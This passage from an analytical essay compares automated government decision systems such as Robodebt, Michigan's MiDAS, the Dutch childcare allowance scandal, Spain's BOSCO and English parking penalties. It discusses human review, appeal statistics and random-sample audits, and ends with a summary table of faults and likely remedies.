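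No rule about who decides the individual case would detect this, because the fault is in how cases reach the official. Detecting it requires comparing the groups, which is a task for system oversight. An authority could also send officials a random selection of files alongside the flagged ones, without revealing which are which. This would help counter another problem Spijkstra mentions. Fraud investigators have organisational and personal reasons to classify what they find as a violation, and a high score gives them another.

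The stakes are also hard to rate in advance. A flag alone may fall below the threshold for involving a human, but it may lead investigators to ask neighbours and colleagues about the recipient's relationships, and Spijkstra points out that benefit sanctions often take effect before the recipient can contest them. The agency would have to rate the whole process from score to sanction, and it seldom knows at the start how many flags will lead to a sanction.

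### BOSCO and the order to disclose its code

BOSCO, the Spanish program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount, involves much smaller sums. A 40 per cent discount on a yearly bill of 600 euros is worth 240 euros. The foundation Civio complained that the program refused eligible widowed people on low incomes.

An official's check could have been worthwhile here even though little was at stake. If a review costs ten euros and corrects half of the wrong refusals, it pays for itself once more than 8.3 per cent of refusals are wrong. If the program wrongly refused every eligible widowed applicant, as Civio claimed, each ten-euro review of those refusals would have prevented an average of 120 euros of harm. An adverse-outcome rule would have required those reviews, whereas a 1,000-euro threshold would have excluded them. The official would still have needed more information than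 the program's message.

Testing the software would have been an even easier remedy. A tester who entered the details of an invented low-income widow and compared the result with the regulation would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. Civio asked for the source code in 2018 so that outsiders could check it. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts agreed.

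On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to provide the code. It held that intellectual property and security, though relevant, did not justify refusing access in this case. It connected the right to public information with the public's ability to check programs that decide on social entitlements. The judgment does not give a refused applicant the right to have an official decide. Access to the code may help her more than that right would, since an expert who finds one faulty line can help everyone affected by it. But Civio waited seven years for the ruling, and in that time a person refused a discount of 240 euros a year could have lost 1,680 euros.

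### Systems that attract no inquiry

All of these cases are known because something went wrong, but authorities also run large systems that nobody has called a scandal. One is Spain's centre for automated traffic reports, with its more than twenty million speeding reports. Swedish student support is a closer comparison with Robodebt, because it too has to deal with incomes that vary over the year. Carney contrasts the two. Both used income data to find overpayments, but in Sweden, case officers explained the calculation to students and let them correct wrong information immediately, without first having to dispute a debt.

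The share of decisions overturned on appeal is a poor way to tell good systems from bad ones. Of the three systems compared here, it makes Michigan's unemployment agency look best and German tax offices look worst. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that came before them. In England, independent tribunals cancel roughly half of the council parking penalties appealed to them. German tax offices receive around three million objections in an ordinary year, and about two thirds end at least partly in the taxpayer's favour.

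A successful appeal against a routine decision does not always mean the decision was wrong. A German taxpayer often wins because she sends a receipt missing from her return, so the original assessment was right on the information available. English councils often withdraw a penalty once a driver appeals because defending it would cost more than it brings in. Neither system is fully automated, as officials and parking wardens handle many of the cases. As with the British benefit sanctions, the figures cover only people who appealed.

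Fewer than one in a hundred English parking penalties reaches a tribunal. If drivers appeal 5,000 out of a million penalties and win half of the appeals, the tribunal cancels only 0.25 per cent of all penalties. This low rate doesn't show that the rest were correct, because no independent person has examined the 995,000 that were not appealed. In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7 per cent of the disputed fraud cases. The extent of the failure became clear when the agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 per cent of them.

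An automated system that has caused no scandal may be accurate, or its mistakes may each be too small for anyone to pursue. To find out which, an authority would have to draw a random sample of uncontested decisions and have independent people decide the cases again. Reviewing 1,000 parking fines this way at ten euros each would cost only 10,000 euros and would show whether the error rate is nearer to 0.2 or 2 per cent.

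### The limits of case evidence

Case reports are useful for tracing how a particular harm came about. They cannot show what proportion of automated systems fail, because journalists and inquiries select cases where something went wrong. Journalists and inquiries also tend to select cases with large losses and many victims, so a comparison of famous cases will make high-stakes systems look more dangerous than low-stakes ones, whatever their real error rates.

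These examples do not isolate the effect of having a human decide. Robodebt combined automation with an unlawful calculation and officials who concealed legal advice. The Dutch scandal combined risk scores with a harsh reading of the law. No country ran the same programme with and without officials on similar groups of people. Michigan came closest, but its investigators did not receive a random share of the cases, so nobody knows what such a comparison would have shown.

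The figures also come from interested parties. The Michigan agency reviewed its own decisions while under pressure from the courts and Congress, which may have made it more willing to reverse them. Claimants' lawyers and the officials who defended the system have opposing interests. People conducting an inquiry can see which warnings turned out to be right, whereas officials at the time may have had dozens to consider.

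The last column of the table is therefore an untested judgement about what would probably have prevented most of the harm.

| System | Decision and stakes | Who considered the case | Main fault | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefit debts averaging about A$2,200; A$1.751 billion in total | Often nobody before the debt; staff in the pilot | Unlawful averaging of income | Legal review before launch, and a duty to act on tribunal rulings |
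| MiDAS | Fraud findings with penalties of up to four times the overpayment | Nobody in 64% of the reviewed cases; an investigator in the rest | Silence treated as fraud; averaged wages | A human decision before any penalty, with freedom to find no intent |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Repayment of a whole year's allowance, often over several years | Officials, then judges | All-or-nothing repayment; biased selection | A proportionate repayment rule and an audit of the selection |
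| Swedish and Danish risk scores | Selection for investigation, possibly followed by loss of benefit | Officials, after the software had flagged someone | Biased and secret scoring | System oversight that compares groups |
| BOSCO | Refusal of a discount worth perhaps a few hundred euros a year | Usually nobody with access to the reasons | Eligible people refused | Tests with invented applicants, or an informed check of refusals |
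| English parking penalties | Small fines in very large numbers | Council staff in many cases; a tribunal on appeal | No systemic fault established | Review on request for contested fines; a random sample for the rest |
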